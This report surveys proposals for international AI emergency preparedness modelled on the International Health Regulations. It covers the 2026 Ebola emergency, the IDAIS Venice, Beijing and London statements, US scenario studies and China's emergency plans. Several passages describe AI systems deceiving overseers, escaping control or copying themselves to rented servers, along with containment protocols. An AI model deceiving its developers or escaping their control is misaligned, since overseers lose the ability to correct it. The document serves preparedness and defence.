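# Proposals for international AI emergency preparedness modelled on global health security

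## How the world handles health emergencies, and why AI researchers look to it

Proposals for international AI emergency preparedness describe how states would warn one another about a dangerous event involving artificial intelligence and respond to it together. No worldwide treaty obliges them to do either. Since 2024, scientists, lawyers and think tanks have published such proposals, several of which cite the International Health Regulations (IHR) as a precedent. These legally binding rules require countries to detect serious health events and report them to the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations.

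The IHR bind 196 countries, according to WHO's online overview, *International Health Regulations*. WHO's member states adopted the present version in 2005, two years after SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread internationally. The older rules covered only a short list of named diseases, so they did not cover new ones. The 2005 version covers any event that endangers public health across borders, whatever its source, so a chemical leak or a batch of contaminated food can qualify. Unlike a treaty, the rules bind every WHO member that does not object by a deadline, so they took effect in almost every country without each having to ratify them.

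### From a first case to a declared emergency

Detection and response begin at the national level. The IHR require each state to build core capacities, the minimum ability to detect, assess, report and respond to a health event. In practice, a state needs clinics that notice an unusual cluster of deaths, laboratories that can identify the cause, and officials in the capital whom both can reach. States have five years to build these capacities and can obtain up to four more. WHO helps countries that ask, but it does not detect events for them.

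According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event after learning of it, then 24 hours to notify WHO if it qualifies. States must report every case of a few diseases, such as smallpox; for other events, officials apply a short test of seriousness and spread. Each country reports through its national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending the information it has, including laboratory results, case counts and the measures it has taken, and must say where it needs help.

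WHO can also pick up an event from informal sources, such as press reports, and ask the state concerned to verify it without waiting for a notification. The state then has 24 hours to give a first reply and share whatever information is available. If the state turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the danger is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Otherwise it keeps most of what states report confidential until certain conditions are met, such as confirmation that the disease is spreading internationally.

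The last step is the formal alarm, the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General decides whether an event meets this definition. The Director-General must first consult the affected country's government, but if they have not agreed within 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead anyway. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who then issues temporary recommendations to all countries.

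Those recommendations are not binding. The legal researcher Reza Khabook, in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), describes a PHEIC as having more authority in practice than in law. Khabook notes that during COVID-19 governments routinely cited the declaration in their decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. A state may also go further than WHO advises if it can justify its measures on public health grounds and tells WHO about them within 48 hours.

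### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In spring 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus triggered almost every part of this procedure, though not in the order the rules set out. The virus is a rare relative of the one that causes most Ebola outbreaks, and it has no licensed vaccine or treatment.

The first person known to have fallen ill, a health worker who died in Bunia in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), developed symptoms on about 24 April. *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026) reports that field tests in Bunia came back negative for Ebola on 30 April. The test kits were designed for the common Zaire type of the virus and could not detect the Bundibugyo type. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* (Anderson, 2026) gives further reasons for the delay: the only laboratory in the country that could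 identify the virus was 1,700 kilometres away in Kinshasa, there was a war in the province, and health workers could easily mistake the early symptoms for malaria or typhoid.

WHO received its first alert on 5 May, about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu that had killed four health workers in four days. WHO's first report on the outbreak (WHO, 2026) describes what followed. A rapid response team investigated on 13 May. On 15 May the laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus in eight samples, and the DRC declared an outbreak the same day. By then the authorities had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. Uganda confirmed one case on 15 May and another on 16 May, both in people who had come from the DRC and had no apparent link to each other.

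The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, consulted both governments and declared a PHEIC. WHO's public statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is dated 17 May and applies the definition part by part. The event was extraordinary because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and unexplained clusters of deaths were appearing across the province, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than the one recorded. The two patients in Kampala showed that the disease had spread internationally, and countries needed to coordinate even to find out how far it had travelled.

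Tedros did all this before convening the Emergency Committee, which no previous Director-General had done. He cited the "scale and speed of the epidemic", according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. The committee met on 19 May and agreed. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the temporary recommendations that followed on 22 May. When WHO published its first outbreak report, the emergency had already been declared, but WHO staff were still following up with the focal points in both countries on the official IHR notification, which formally comes near the start of the process.

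The formal process was fast, with about two days between laboratory confirmation and the declaration. Confirmation took longer. It came three weeks after the first known illness, and possibly much longer after the outbreak began, since Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous pathogens, thought in May that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months before. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) ranks it as the largest Ebola outbreak on record at the time of its announcement, five times the size of the West African one when that became public in 2014. The IHR's time limits could not speed up detection, because they start only when somebody knows there is something to report. When the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that WHO had been "a little late", Tedros answered that detection is the countries' job: "We don't replace the country's work, we only support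 them."

The declaration's effect is harder to judge. WHO advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel, but within days the United States had barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada had suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for ninety days. Khabook argues in Völkerrechtsblog that such blanket bans risk breaching the IHR and give the next country with an outbreak a reason not to report it. Uganda controlled its outbreak quickly, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records no new cases there since 16 July. The epidemic kept growing in the DRC. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths there by 2 December, with teams still following up only about 80% of exposed people each week, against a target of 95%. Nobody can know how the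 year would have gone without the declaration, but it clearly could not replace laboratories, staff and safe roads.

### What would count as an AI emergency

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm or, by some definitions, could have caused it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents. They note that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared definitions across laws and databases and found no agreement on whether an event must cause actual harm to count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes even alleged harms.

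A near miss is an incident that came close to causing harm and revealed a weakness. In one good example from the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues examined, a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) left its database exposed. The resulting harm scored 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the hole. The incident mattered mainly as a warning to anyone running a similar system.

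An AI emergency is an incident, or a cluster of them, that threatens severe harm across borders and needs urgent joint action. Very few incidents come close to this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reports about 400 documented AI incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. These counts depend on how closely people watch for incidents as well as on how many occur, and they are a poor guide to how many were grave.

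In one plausible emergency, a criminal group uses a commercial AI model to find and exploit a flaw in software that hospitals in thirty countries run. Staff at the company that developed the model notice a few accounts producing unusual attack code, but they cannot see whether the code worked. Hospitals on three continents see their systems fail and cannot tell that the failures are connected, or that an AI model was involved. Each country's cybersecurity agency knows of only a few local break-ins. The company can close the accounts, but the group already knows about the flaw, and the hospitals that are still running need a warning within hours. Parts of this are no longer hypothetical. The first of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues examined is a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign carried out with AI assistance. Under their criteria, the case called for immediate escalation from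 national handling to international coordination.

Like Ebola, harm from AI can cross borders, but it needs no traveller to carry it, because people in most countries can reach the same model on the same day. For this reason, the World Internet Conference argues that national rules alone cannot contain the risk. Among other evidence, it cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which counted 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 hit more than one member state. Those 322 are only about 3% of the total, but they amount to nearly one a day. The count includes cyberattacks of every kind, with or without AI.

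Only a few parties also hold the early evidence. In the DRC they were a few clinics and a provincial laboratory, while with AI it is often the developer, who may see a model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next, because the harm happens outside the developer's systems. The IHR address this kind of problem by legally requiring the party that has the evidence to report it, an approach that understandably appeals to people who study AI.

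AI harms can also spread quickly. When users of the chatbot Grok began making fake images of real people without their consent, Grok produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would have produced some 480,000 images in the three days that the IHR allow for assessing and notifying an event. The need to act quickly is a reason to want something like the IHR for AI, but the IHR's own deadlines may be too long.

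The comparison has other weaknesses, and the same few affect nearly every proposal. The IHR place duties on governments, but the evidence of an AI incident usually belongs to a private company, which may be in a different country from the victims and may have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose it. The cause may also be unclear. A laboratory can determine whether a blood sample contains Bundibugyo virus, but Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can tell from a single conversation whether a chatbot user's psychological harm would have happened without the AI. Finally, the incident may be deliberate. An attacker, unlike a virus, can read a public warning and change methods, and a government that ran the attack itself is unlikely to report it.

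### Three degrees of borrowing

A plan "modelled on the IHR" might reproduce one of their articles or might only mention them in a footnote. The closer a proposal stays to the IHR, the more their record, good and bad, counts as evidence for or against it. This report uses three degrees of closeness: borrowing by name, by function and by rule. The paper by Gomez and colleagues contains an example of each.

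Borrowing by name means citing the health system as a precedent without taking anything specific from it. Their introduction does this when it lists the IHR alongside precedents from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, as examples of fields with decades of experience in deciding which events to escalate. The reader does not yet learn what a rule for AI should contain.

Borrowing by function means giving an AI body or procedure the same purpose as its health counterpart while letting it work differently. The paper's eight criteria form a flowchart that sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert to other countries, and those that need no international response. The IHR's test for reporting sorts health events in a similar way. But the flowchart also includes questions of its own, such as whether AI was a cause, and its method of grouping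 small incidents with a shared root cause comes from European Union rules for financial firms.

Borrowing by rule means copying a specific provision. The third of the eight criteria calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, when a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or when a developer loses control of a system. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the always-notify list, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported.

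The AI list is only a loose copy of the health list, which names diseases that a laboratory can confirm. Two competent engineers could look at the same logs and disagree about whether "loss of developer control" had happened. The Ebola outbreak also shows the limits of lists in general. Ebola is not on the always-notify list, but listing it would have made little difference in late April 2026, because the tests in Bunia had come back negative.

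## The 2024 Venice statement and its call for emergency preparedness agreements

In September 2024 about thirty scientists and policy experts, most of them Chinese or Western, met in Venice and signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The statement calls for states to conclude "emergency preparedness agreements" and create an international body through which national AI safety authorities would work together. It mentions neither WHO nor the IHR, so at most it borrows functions from the global health system. Some of the similarity may be coincidental, since any plan for countries to warn one another needs a domestic office to detect problems and a contact abroad to notify.

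### From red lines to emergencies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, convened the first dialogue with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI labs. It started inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five dialogues so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

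The emergency proposals took shape over the first three IDAIS meetings. After the meeting near Oxford, IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments track AI incidents, monitor large data centres and require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, open-source copies included. The participants also called for red lines that no AI system may cross and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, "including all copies". Governments would cooperate to make sure they could carry out these shutdowns.

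In Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, unduly increase their own power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or keep misleading their designers and regulators about the other four red lines. These limits are of little use without enforcement, which became the topic in Venice six months later, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes.

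The Venice plan grew out of a list of prohibitions, which helps explain why it focuses first on keeping developers from building dangerous systems and gives less space to what should happen if that fails. The present IHR, by contrast, grew out of an outbreak and deal mainly with what officials do once people are falling ill.

The Beijing text cites a nuclear precedent, recalling that scientists and governments together "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, likens the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from East and West together and influenced several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so this flattering comparison comes from the host. It is still useful, because the Venice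 plan has more in common with arms control than with the IHR, though it contains elements of both. Arms control aims to stop states from building something and to check that they have stopped, while the IHR focus on telling other countries quickly when something has happened.

No state is a party to the statement, so its only authority is that of the people who signed it. They included the Turing laureates Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute also signed, as did people from Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, which both build advanced models. Zhang, quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, thought that many governments, including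 China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a "critical and credible source" in writing policy, but gave no example.

### National authorities and a shared contingency plan

Under the Venice statement, each state would first develop authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its own territory. The IHR also start at the national level, with the core capacities. A country without staff who can recognise an AI incident would be in the same position as the DRC in late April 2026, with nothing yet to report.

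There is little similarity beyond that, because the IHR specify the capacities and give states a deadline for building them. The Venice signatories wanted states to adequately fund their AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, but most such institutes have no power to enforce rules. An "authority" that can respond to an incident would need some enforcement powers, such as the power to demand a company's records at short notice. Nothing in the statement covers how an institute would acquire such powers or how poorer countries would pay for an authority.

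This second omission could matter in practice. The IHR cover almost every country because an outbreak can start anywhere. Advanced AI models come from only a few countries, but a network limited to those countries could be slow to recognise an attack that does harm elsewhere. In the hospital attack imagined in the previous section, the victims were in thirty countries, many of which would have no AI developer and no institute. The network would learn about the suspicious accounts from the company, but it would have no partner to call in most of the places where hospitals were failing. It could take days to connect the accounts to the failures.

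The national authorities would then work out a global contingency plan for severe incidents. The IHR require each country to have its own emergency response plan, but internationally they provide a general procedure that is the same for Ebola as for a chemical leak. A global contingency plan for AI would presumably be more specific and settle in advance, for example, which government asks which cloud provider to cut off a model that its developer can no longer control.

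The Venice signatories left the plan's contents open. The shutdown procedure from the first dialogue is an obvious candidate, but it works only if someone controls every copy of the model. A company has that control when it runs the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on a private machine, and no government can recall it. A plan for that case would have to protect the likely targets, which is closer to how health officials respond to a virus, since they cannot recall that either.

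### The international body and its minimum set of measures

The Venice statement proposes an international body to bring the national authorities together. The body would help them develop and audit safety regulations and ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures. Later, it could set standards and use verification methods to enforce them. The signatories did not explicitly give it any of WHO's emergency functions, such as receiving urgent notifications or declaring an emergency.

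Gardels reprints the recommendations in slightly different wording, in which auditing is only "eventual" and research on safety and verification should in time receive a third of AI research and development spending. The other version has "auditing" without the qualifier and "a significant fraction" instead of a third. The wording was presumably still changing at the end of the meeting, and auditing may have been one of the points on which participants hesitated.

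The statement lists the minimum set of measures twice, and the lists differ. In the summary, states commit to model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. In the fuller version, the international body ensures registration, disclosure and tripwires, while unnamed "experts and safety authorities" see to incident reporting and contingency plans. Read literally, the fuller version does not have the body make states adopt incident reporting. This is probably careless drafting, but a group that had started from the IHR is unlikely to have made the mistake, because the duty to report is central to the IHR.

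Registration is the oldest of the measures. The Beijing version covers both finished models and training runs, the long computations that produce them, once they pass a threshold of computing power or capability. Governments would then know which advanced systems exist within their borders and have the means to stop their distribution. The IHR have no equivalent, and no country registers a virus with WHO before an outbreak. A register would still be useful in an emergency, because an official who learns that attackers are using a particular model needs to know whom to call. It could save a few hours of searching if its entries were current and included the companies that run copies of other developers' models.

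The Venice statement does not define disclosure. At the first dialogue, participants had asked developers to give authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems would behave. Authorities would receive this information before anything went wrong, whereas the IHR require states to share information only once an event has begun.

Incident reporting is the measure with the clearest health counterpart, but the statement covers it in only half a sentence. Elsewhere, the signatories suggest "centralized AI incident tracking databases" as one part of monitoring models after release. The statement does not distinguish between recording incidents for later study and warning people who must act immediately, which is mainly what IHR notification is for. A researcher studying a year of entries might discover that one type of safeguard keeps failing,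 whether the entries arrived within a day or a month, but a hospital administrator needs the warning the same day.

The emergency section of the statement mentions tripwires without explaining the term. A tripwire is a level of capability or a behaviour, agreed in advance, that obliges a developer or state to act. The section on safety assurance describes something similar, an early-warning threshold, which is a level of capability at which a model may be near a red line. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can guide a student through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. If that capability is above the threshold, limited testing would no longer be enough, even though the model has not been released and has harmed nobody. The developer would have to give the authorities a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community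 that the design is safe. The state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release.

A tripwire resembles the always-notify list in that both fix in advance what must trigger action, so that nobody has to argue about it under pressure. But the list covers events that have already happened, such as a case of smallpox, while a tripwire goes off in an AI laboratory, when the right response may be simply to stop. The true health counterpart would be the rules on what laboratories may do with dangerous viruses, which are not part of the IHR.

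### Verification and access to markets

The third part of the statement, after emergency agreements and safety assurance, concerns research on verification. Governments would first use the new methods to check what developers report about their own tests and safeguards. Later, states might check one another, for example on whether a country has declared all its large training runs. The signatories mention independent audits, software that leaves an audit trail, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The idea comes from arms control, where states check one another's declarations rather than relying on trust. Under the IHR, verification means only that WHO asks a government about a rumour, and nobody inspects anything without that government's consent. This may be why nearly every country could accept the arrangement.

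The Venice statement's wording on enforcement is milder than that of the Beijing statement. In Beijing, the group proposed that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations met global standards "as determined by an international audit". AI companies from countries with lax rules would be shut out of foreign markets, and the signatories expected this to prevent anyone from developing or deploying systems that breach the red lines. The Venice statement lists conditions on market access as one example of the "incentives and penalty mechanisms" that states can use on one another, and no longer ties them to an international audit. It also leaves unclear whether the penalty would fall on a country whose laws are inadequate or on a single company that ignores adequate ones.

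The IHR, by contrast, contain no trade penalty for a state that breaks them, and one of their stated purposes is to avoid unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade. The reason is that a government that expects to suffer for reporting an outbreak will be tempted to wait, which is also why Khabook objected to the Ebola travel bans.

The same objection holds only partly for AI, because a trade penalty can attach to different conduct. If states lose market access for refusing to register models or for hiding an incident, the penalty gives them a reason to be open, which the IHR lack. But if they lose access because of what a report reveals, the penalty discourages reporting. For example, a model that escapes its developer's control and copies itself to other servers would cross a red line on the Beijing list. A government that reported this would be warning its neighbours,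 but also supplying evidence that its own regulation had failed. A careful agreement would have to punish concealment and spare honest reports. The Venice statement does not make this distinction, so its strongest enforcement tool could weaken the reporting that its emergency plan depends on.

A market penalty would also work mainly on companies that sell abroad, and would do little to a military laboratory or a criminal group that fine-tunes a downloaded model. The United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, could not shut each other out without greatly harming themselves, and each would suspect the other of using safety standards to protect its own industry. An independent audit would at least give them a common set of findings to argue about, so dropping it from the Venice text was probably a step backwards.

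### The questions that Venice left open

Unlike the IHR, the statement does not name an organisation to act as the international body, define which incidents states must report, set a deadline for reporting them, or give anyone the power to decide that an emergency exists.

It would be unfair to hold a three-day meeting to the standard of a negotiated legal instrument. Governments did not have to choose an institution when they adopted the present IHR in 2005, because WHO had existed for more than half a century. In Venice, choosing the United Nations, the network of AI safety institutes or a new agency would have started an argument that the participants had no mandate to resolve, and could have lost them signatures. A reporting deadline would also have been premature, because the difference between one day and three matters little until states agree on what counts as a reportable incident.

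But that only partly excuses the vagueness, because the statement is more precise elsewhere. Its section on safety assurance is more than twice as long as the one on emergency agreements. It calls for outside auditors to examine models before deployment, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and for engineers to have professional duties like those of doctors and lawyers. A group that agreed on that much could have added a few lines on who warns whom. The emergency section is probably thinner because the gathering was led by computer scientists, who knew more about testing models than about running a crisis.

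The most serious gap in the statement is the lack of a decision-maker who could put a global contingency plan into effect. States could add a deadline or a list of incidents later without changing anything else, but the choice of decision-maker affects the whole design. If the national authorities had to agree unanimously, the country where the incident began could block the alarm, and that country would often have the most to lose from it. The IHR avoid this by allowing the Director-General to declare an emergency without the affected government's agreement. The Venice group could have adopted the principle that no state may veto a warning about an incident on its own territory, without choosing an organisation. Chinese and American signatories might have found even this too much to ask of their governments. If so, the omission hides a disagreement that any real treaty would have to address.

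### What Shanghai and London kept

A consensus text is better judged by whether later work fills in its gaps than by whether it is complete. The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the resulting statement, summarises the statement's three requests: safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, and research on systems that are safe by design. Emergency preparedness, the first of the Venice statement's three headings, is not among them. The red lines and safety assurance carried over from earlier dialogues, as did the call for an international body, which would now coordinate standards and verification.

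Earlier statements had placed the gravest dangers mostly in the future, as Concordia AI observes, but the Shanghai signatories believed that some existing systems already tended to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Despite this, they mainly asked for prevention rather than emergency plans. Perhaps they judged that a system that deceives its developers is best stopped before release, since developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

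But Concordia AI and several partners also ran a workshop in Shanghai that month on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The partners included the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and a governance institute at Tsinghua, and the heads of all three had signed the Venice statement. Emergency planning seems to have moved from the scientists' public statements to a smaller group of policy specialists, who met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. Chinese officials were using similar language by then, and the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) endorses "risk warning and emergency response systems".

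In London in April 2026, the fifth dialogue addressed attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the dialogue's full statement. The signatories predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and thought that some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. Their examples included shutdowns of hospitals, water systems and air traffic control.

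The Venice plan would have been too slow for an emergency on that timetable, and the London text leaves out most of its institutions. The London text has no international body of safety authorities, global contingency plan, model registration or market penalty. It keeps the tripwires but defines them more precisely. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability, and a model that reached one would have to be tested before release and might be delayed. A "legal compact" would make this binding. The signatories were especially concerned about models with published weights, since nobody can reverse such a release.

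The London group also came closer than the Venice group to the warning function of the IHR. Governments and industry would share indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack, so that they could detect and disrupt misuse together. The signatories considered arrangements between the leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, essential to this. In the hospital example, such a channel could pass the company's evidence about the attack code to another country's cybersecurity agency. Agencies outside the leading countries might still receive no warning, whereas the IHR cover almost every country. The statement does not require anyone to share indicators or set a deadline for doing so.

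Unlike the Venice text, the London text refers to health protection when it discusses biology. The signatories want tiers of oversight for AI systems that resemble biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take according to how dangerous their microbes are. Authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems, so that developers would not be the only judges of the risk. This proposal borrows the function of laboratory safety rules, which is to prevent accidents. The signatories also want governments to pay particular attention to regions with weak biosecurity, because gaps there leave everyone exposed. The same argument supports core capacities, which the Venice text left out, but the London group applied it to detecting pathogens rather than AI incidents.

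In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which did not come from the dialogues, Bengio and more than 400 other scientists also asked for mandatory reporting to an international body. Organisations would have to report any security incident in which an AI model escapes its containment. This duty is far narrower than the one proposed in Venice, but it specifies what event triggers a report.

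## Detecting and handling AI emergencies at home

A duty to report escaped AI models, like the one the open letter proposes, is useful only if somebody notices the escape and knows where to report it. The IHR address the same problem through core capacities. An international AI body would rely on governments at least as heavily as WHO does, because much of the early evidence would be in company records that only a national authority can demand.

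In the hospital attack imagined earlier, the company that spots a few accounts producing attack code needs a responsible authority to call and a channel that somebody watches at night. Whoever answers must be trained well enough to suspect a link between those accounts and a hospital failure in another city. Somebody then needs the legal power to demand the company's logs or order a cloud provider to shut down a server. These people also need drills, because most of them would be handling such an emergency for the first time. An authority, a channel, trained responders, legal powers and drills would together be the AI equivalent of core capacities. The most detailed work on them concerns the United States and China.

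### Three scenarios for the US government

By 2024 the US government had long prepared for terrorism and pandemics, but its National Preparedness Report, an official review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether federal officials could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. They adapted scenario analysis, a planning technique in which experts write plausible stories about the future and use them to find weak points. For each story, they listed how officials might learn of the danger and what they could do about it, then noted what was missing. They required only that a story be plausible and did not estimate its likelihood.

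In the first scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research, about tenfold by early estimates. Tests suggest that the system can almost deceive the people overseeing it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but managers refuse for fear of competitors, and the system eventually escapes human control. Some worried employees want to alert the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. In the second scenario, a more cautious company stops development because its safeguards are not ready, but a foreign state steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model whose safeguards look adequate. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around them, and people start using the model to help make biological weapons.

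Wasil and colleagues found that a warning could fail at several stages. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, developers had to give the government the results of their safety tests, but they had no duty to report a dangerous capability that an engineer came across outside a formal test. A junior official who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Even if the warning reached the right person, there was little agreement on what to do next.

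Wasil and colleagues sketched the first 48 hours of a response to the runaway research system, in which officials would halt its development, secure its weights and call in AI and security experts. They recommended mainly prevention for stolen or published weights, which nobody can take back. The Venice statement also emphasised prevention.

Their ten recommendations cover all five elements above. Government staff would interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, and people trained to recognise an AI threat would answer a hotline. Inspectors would work inside AI companies, as they already do at American nuclear plants. A new AI emergency preparedness office would forecast dangerous capabilities, alert the president and write response plans, with triggers and contact details for people at AI companies and cloud providers. Regular drills would test the plans.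 Wasil and colleagues took the idea for the office partly from the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, so they borrowed by function, but from an American health institution rather than the IHR.

The study is a thought experiment, and nobody ran its scenarios with real officials, so it cannot show how long a warning would have taken to reach the president. The choice of scenarios also favours some of the remedies, since two of the three include worried employees, which makes interviews and hotlines look valuable. In the hospital attack, the company's staff know only about some odd accounts, so a call from them would achieve little unless the same office was also hearing from hospitals.

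In 2025, the research institute RAND Europe published work by Somani and colleagues on preparing for incidents in which humans lose control of an AI system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a set of protocols for detecting, escalating and containing such incidents. The paper cites it for two measures against a model that copies itself onto rented servers. Cloud companies would watch their machines for signs of copying and cut off the hardware the copies need. These measures give emergency staff ways to respond after a model escapes, which the American study mostly lacks.

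Much of what Wasil and colleagues described in Washington has since changed. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which ended the federal duty to share test results. Later that year, the AI Safety Institute, one of the agencies they had suggested for the interviews, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report serious incidents, so an early warning may now go to a state government that has no intelligence service and no authority over foreign policy. The cautious company in the second scenario has also become harder to rely on. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. A pause would now depend on what the company decided at the time.

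### AI in China's national emergency plan

China has a more complete system, at least on paper. In February 2025 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace one from 2005. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

The main text of the plan, published in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mentions AI security once, as the last item in a long list of things that officials must monitor, which also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and irregularities in financial markets. The plan defines four types of emergency (natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order) without mentioning AI. Zhang and colleagues write that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national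 disasters", which goes further than the text. The plan also names no agency to lead the response to an AI emergency.

Officials would probably classify an AI emergency by the harm it did. An attack on hospital computers would count as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan treats as a kind of accident, and the Cyberspace Administration of China would coordinate the response. The National Health Commission would handle an outbreak caused by a pathogen made with AI help. This is sensible while the main task is to treat patients or restore computers, since those agencies already know how. It would work less well for a model that had copied itself to servers in several provinces but had not yet harmed anyone, because its potential effects might concern several agencies and none would clearly be in charge.

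The plan's general rules would still apply. Any organisation involved in an emergency must report it truthfully to the local authorities, and local officials may not delay, falsify or suppress reports to their superiors. The plan sorts most emergencies into four grades, and an event that might develop into one of the two most serious must be reported up the chain immediately, however minor it looks. For improbable but extreme events, officials should raise the level of response without hesitation. They can close premises, halt business and requisition property. The agencies responsible for emergency plans must hold regular drills, and officials who neglect them can be punished.

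Most elements of an AI core capacity are therefore present in some form, including the legal powers that AI safety institutes usually lack. The plan has much less on warning other countries. Information flows up from villages and companies to Beijing, and the only international cooperation included is between emergency rescue teams. For disease, the IHR fill this gap by requiring a national focal point. China would need something similar for AI before its domestic reporting could help a hospital in Brazil.

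### The TC260 guide

In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), applied this emergency system to AI with a guide for generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the guide covers the companies that run these services and the government departments that respond to incidents. Under the guide, companies should set up a response team, train it regularly and prepare separate measures for different types and levels of incident.

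The guide has ten categories of incident. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) mentions content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks among them. Severity depends on factors such as the importance of the affected service and data and the size of the business losses. According to Digital Policy Alert, the four levels in the December 2024 draft were particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. The final version calls for immediate reporting of incidents at "Level 3 and above" and routine reporting of the rest. If the guide numbers its levels as the national plan does, with level one the most severe, routine reporting applies only to the mildest incidents.

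The four phases follow China's Emergency Response Law, which officials already use for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues suggested measures for each phase to address catastrophic risks, by which they mainly mean weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

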